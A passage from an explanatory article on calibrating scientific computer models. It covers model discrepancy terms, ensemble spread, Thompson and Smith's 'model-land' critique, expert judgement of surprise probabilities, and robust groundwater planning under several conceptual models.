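| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data make the modeller more confident in a wrong value. With 91 observations at efforts up to 4, the true value is more than six standard deviations from the estimate. The estimate also depends on where the observations lie, because the best-fitting straight line has a different slope on each part of the curve.

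With β at 0.565, the model predicts 3.39 units of work at an effort of 6, while the real machine produces 3.00. At an effort of 20, the prediction is 74% too high. Using the true efficiency of 0.65 would make these forecasts worse, giving 3.90 at an effort of 6, because the calibrated value is too low and this partly makes up for the missing friction.

O'Hagan's other example is a forecast in time. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools, and the model has the wrong formula for the cooling. When calibrated on 91 measurements up to time 1, while the object is still warming, the model forecasts a peak at time 5.00, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The real peak comes at 2.24. Calibrating on measurements up to time 4, which include the peak, gives an estimate of 2.52 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the estimate is still about seven standard deviations too late.

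### What the discrepancy term can and can't do

Adding a discrepancy term to the machine model makes the estimate of β much less certain, and extra data no longer make the modeller surer of a wrong value. But the estimate still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data are good and improve with more data, but more observations at efforts below 4 don't improve the prediction for an effort of 6.

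But every value of β fits the data perfectly if the discrepancy has the right shape, as the table shows for two values.

| Effort | Real work | Discrepancy if β is 0.65 | Discrepancy if β is 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.069 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.082 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.033 |
| 6 | 3.000 | −0.900 | −0.300 |

Observations at efforts up to 4 can't distinguish the two. A Gaussian process centred on zero gives more probability to curves that stay near zero, and so to the lower β, which is probably why the estimates are too low. Far beyond the data, the expected discrepancy returns to zero, so the central forecast is the calibrated model's output. The margin of error is wide, but O'Hagan warns that it may still be too narrow.

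Knowledge of the missing physics can help. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) required the discrepancy to start from zero with zero slope and to be decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as expected of friction. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) reports that, with 31 observations, these constraints raise the estimate from 0.535 to 0.641. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), the 2014 study found that only knowing the form of the discrepancy beforehand can reduce the bias.

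Even rough knowledge can limit a forecast. Suppose the modeller knows that β is 0.65 and that friction losses grow at least as fast at high efforts as at low ones. The loss grew from 0.118 to 0.433 between efforts of 2 and 4, so at an effort of 6 it must be at least 0.748, and the machine can produce at most 3.15 units of work. The true figure is 3.00. This limit depends on an understanding of friction that measurements at efforts below 4 could not provide. It is also only an upper limit, so a machine that seized up at an effort of 5 and produced no work would still satisfy it.

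### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Modellers first have to notice that they need a discrepancy term. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding one when the errors left after calibration follow a smooth pattern. The errors in the machine example follow such a pattern, with the calibrated line 0.054 too low at an effort of 1 and 0.093 too high at an effort of 4. But this check can detect only an error that has already affected the data. The population model without a ceiling was less than 2% off for six years, and errors in counting the population would have hidden any pattern that small.

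Some methods put the error term inside the model's equations instead of adding it to the output, and others train a machine-learned model to predict the discrepancy. Smyl (2025) reviews both. A correction inside the equations can affect several outputs consistently. In a groundwater model, for example, a term for missing inflow would change both the water levels and the flow into the river. But the modeller still has to estimate the correction from the same record and assume how it will behave under new conditions.

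Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, try to recover the true parameters by splitting the discrepancy into parts:

discrepancy = error at the true parameter value + error from using a wrong value + remainder

The second part is proportional to how far the parameter is from the truth, and the remainder allows for a more complicated relationship. To make the split unique, the modeller has to state the average of the first part over a chosen range of conditions, which is zero by default.

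The 2022 paper, by Xiong and a different Li, had introduced the split without the remainder. Its results for the simple machine show how much that statement matters. All the estimates below use 31 observations, and the first comes from O'Hagan.

| Assumption about the discrepancy | Estimate of β (true value 0.65) |
| --- | --- |
| None exists | 0.570 |
| Smooth curve of unknown shape | 0.535 |
| Starts at zero, then falls | 0.641 |
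| Averages zero over all the data | 0.574 |
| Averages zero at efforts below 1 | 0.629 |
| Has its true average over all the data | 0.650 |

A modeller who knows only that friction is small at low effort can reach 0.629, a real improvement from so little knowledge. The default barely improves on ignoring the discrepancy.

Li and Xiong used the 2026 version to predict how the mirrors in chip-making equipment respond to heat, and it was accurate at temperatures far above those in the calibration data. This is good evidence that a forecast can extend beyond its data when the same physical parameters still govern the outcome, but much weaker evidence about a process that begins only under the new conditions, as the reactions on polar clouds did.

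### What the spread of an ensemble covers

Forecasters often represent uncertainty with an ensemble instead. Varying the parameters of one model shows how much the forecast depends on them, with the equations held fixed. Suppose the first population modeller keeps every growth rate that brings the model within 5% of the year-6 count. These rates range from 0.488 to 0.505 and give forecasts of about 17,000 to 24,000 for year 20. The real population that year is 957, so even the lowest forecast is about 18 times the true value.

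An ensemble of different models also covers some differences in structure, such as how the models calculate clouds. But it can't reveal an error that they all share. Write each model's forecast as

forecast of model i = truth + shared error + individual error of model i

Subtracting one model's forecast from another's cancels both the true value and any error the models share. The spread of the forecasts therefore depends only on the models' individual errors, however large the shared error is. Averaging the forecasts reduces the individual errors but not the shared one.

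The spread can also be too wide, because an ensemble may include models that other evidence counts against, such as the version of CESM2 that simulated a last ice age that was far too cold.

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, make a more basic objection to deriving probabilities from a group of models. The starting state of a model is a finite list of numbers, so forecasters can work out which states fit the observations and sample from them, but they can't sample the possible model structures in the same way. If 18 of 20 climate models predict more than 2 °C of warming, the 90% is the share of those models that predict it, and forecasters need a further reason to treat it as the probability that the world will warm that much.

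### Widening a range by judgement

For warming by the end of this century, the IPCC's 2013 report started from the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the models' results. This range contains the middle 90% of the results, but instead of giving it a 90% probability, the report called it only "likely", which the IPCC uses for a probability of at least 66%. Thompson and Smith describe the judgement as a chance of about two in three, the minimum for "likely".

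Suppose the models' 90% range is 3 to 5 °C and the experts give the outcome a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. If the extra uncertainty is the same on both sides, the probability of more than 5 °C rises from 5% to about 17%. For a normal distribution, the adjusted 90% range is 1.7 times as wide, or 2.3 to 5.7 °C. That could easily change the design of a sea wall. But "likely" doesn't specify how far outside the range the outcome might fall, or on which side, so a planner who needs those figures has to make further assumptions.

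Expert judgement can also replace a statistical estimate of the discrepancy. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a guide to statistical methods for simulation models, suggests using an expert's beliefs about a model's deficiencies when there are too few observations to estimate the discrepancy.

### Escape from model-land

Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean an imaginary world in which the simulation is perfect, so the share of runs with a given outcome equals that outcome's real probability. They describe two ways out of model-land.

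The first way is to test the model repeatedly on outcomes not used to build it. This works for weather and similar forecasts, and it also shows how far ahead they are useful. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that takes 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. For a heatwave in Pakistan in 2018, a reasonably confident forecast was possible several days ahead, early enough to be useful. When tests show that a forecast contains no useful information, the charities can decide on other grounds.

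When the outcome will come too late for such tests, Thompson and Smith recommend expert judgement, informed by how well the model simulates the past and by its known faults. They say the forecaster should then publish the probability of a "Big Surprise", in which something the model can't simulate turns out to matter. They cite the IPCC's judgement as an example.

A Big Surprise makes the model's probabilities irrelevant, so the forecaster can't just adjust them slightly. If s is the probability of a surprise,

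probability of event = (1 − s) × model's probability + s × probability of event given a surprise

The last probability is usually unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose s is 10%. If the model gives an event a probability of 50%, the true figure is between 45 and 55%, and the surprise makes little difference. If the model gives a flood a probability of 1%, the range is 0.9 to 10.9%. For rare events, the chance that the model fails may matter more than the probability it calculates.

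Thompson and Smith base part of their case on the hawkmoth effect, whose general form is disputed. Their proposal doesn't need it, because a missing process can ruin a forecast without any chaos. They are also too dismissive of statistical methods. They class calculating the size of a model's discrepancy from reality as a technique that assumes a perfect model, but Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced the discrepancy because models are imperfect. The two sides disagree less about long-range forecasts, since O'Hagan also holds that these depend on prior knowledge that the data can't supply.

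### Can anyone check the judgement?

One objection is that an expert's probability of a surprise is even harder to test than the model. Nobody can score the IPCC's two-thirds probability until the end of the century, and then only against one outcome. The probability that this outcome falls inside the models' range is 0.90 on the models' account and 0.67 on the experts'. An outcome inside the range would therefore favour the models' account by a factor of only 1.35, while one outside it would favour the experts' by a factor of 3.3, which is still weak evidence.

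The experts may also overlook what the models leave out or get wrong. Thompson and Smith point out that the IPCC authors who made the judgement had worked on the models themselves. An expert on stratospheric chemistry in 1984 might well have widened the range for ozone loss, but probably not by enough to include the Antarctic ozone hole.

Thompson and Smith's best reply is that nobody can avoid judgement. A forecaster who presents the models' range as a 90% range for the real world has implicitly judged the models' structure to be perfect, which is often demonstrably false. They add that structured procedures exist for collecting expert judgements. In one such procedure, experts give probabilities for questions whose answers will soon be known, and those who do well are given more weight. But success on those questions may not carry over to a forecast for 2100, for the same reasons that a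 model's success may not.

The reply is a convincing argument for stating some chance of failure, but it doesn't establish that 10% is a better figure than 30%. In a few fields, past failures give a rough starting point, such as Bredehoeft's 20 to 30% for groundwater models. Elsewhere, it is probably safer to try several values and see whether the decision changes.

### Alternative conceptual models

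A single probability of surprise does not describe what the surprise might be. Hydrologists can be more specific by building several conceptual models of the same aquifer. Enemark and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of developing one agreed model and adding detail to it. Added detail turns some structural uncertainty into parameter uncertainty, which is easier to handle, but it makes the model slower and harder to calibrate.

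Ideally, the alternative models would be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Enemark and colleagues report that several researchers consider full coverage impossible in practice. Modellers therefore revise the set as new data arrive, rejecting models that the data contradict and adding others that the data suggest. The alternatives must also be relevant to the model's purpose, but only 33 of the 59 studies in the review stated that purpose in their introductions.

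A set of similar models can understate the uncertainty in a forecast. Carrera and Pool (2014), in *Addressing Conceptual Model Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Model Prediction Errors*, compared two kinds of model of the Mar del Plata aquifer in Argentina. One kind divided the aquifer into zones based on its geology, and the other generated many statistically plausible patterns of its properties. Both kinds fitted past data about equally well, but the geological models predicted much better. The many statistical versions were also too close to the most likely one to represent the real uncertainty. Carrera and Pool conclude that the available methods depend heavily on the modeller's ingenuity in thinking of alternatives, and suggest that peer review may therefore assess uncertainty better than purely statistical methods.

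### Choosing a plan that works under several models

Carrera and Pool also argue that admitting doubt about the model can lead to a different decision. Suppose a town must decide how much groundwater to pump, and hydrologists have three conceptual models of where most of the pumped water could come from: leakage through the layer above, flow through the sides, or storage that will run down. The table gives the net benefit of each plan in millions, using invented figures.

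| Plan | Leakage from above | Flow from the sides | Mostly storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pump 10 units | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Pump 6 units | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Pump 3 units | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the hydrologists give the models probabilities of 80, 15 and 5%, pumping 10 units has the highest average benefit, at 7.9. With probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%, pumping 6 units is best, with an average benefit of 4.8 against 4.0 for 10 units. The choice therefore depends on probabilities that the hydrologists may have little basis for.

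The town could instead compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best plan under the same model. The largest regret under any model is 11 million for pumping 10 units, 4 million for pumping 6 and 7 million for pumping 3, and pumping 6 units is never the worst choice.

This rule avoids the need for probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched model as much influence as a plausible one. If somebody adds a model in which pumping more than 3 units draws in salt water and costs the town 10 million, the rule switches to pumping 3, however improbable the salt water is. A plan that works under every model on the list may still fail under one that nobody thought of, which is partly why reversible plans are valuable. The town could start with 6 units and increase to 10 after five years if the measurements agree with the leakage model.

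### Watching for early signs of failure

Such a plan needs measurements for which the models give different predictions early on. Water levels at the town's wells might fall similarly under all three models for several years. A well in the layer above would be more informative, because its level should fall clearly only if leakage is the main source. Enemark and colleagues report that finding data that can distinguish between the models and are also relevant to the forecast is an unsolved problem in many studies.

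The town should also decide beforehand what reading will make it change its plan. If each yearly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 64%. If the errors are independent from year to year, acting only after two alarms in a row reduces the chance of a needless change to about 5%. It also delays the response to a real problem by a year.

In the population example, monitoring would have worked fairly well. The original forecast is 5.4% too high in year 8 and 8.9% too high in year 9, so counts with a 5% margin of error would probably trigger two alarms in a row by year 9. That would be 11 years before year 20, when the forecast is badly wrong.

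Recalibrating the model every year could hide this warning. The growth rate that matches the latest count is 0.497 in year 6, 0.493 in year 8, 0.486 in year 10 and 0.447 in year 14. Each adjustment restores the fit, and the early ones look like routine corrections. A modeller who keeps the original forecast and records each change can see that the rate keeps falling, which a fixed parameter shouldn't do.

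People also have to believe the warning and still have time to act on it. NASA's team at first did not believe the warning about the ozone hole. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so even an immediate end to production could not have closed the hole quickly. Where the damage is slow to reverse, a planner who waits for clear evidence that the model has failed may act too late.
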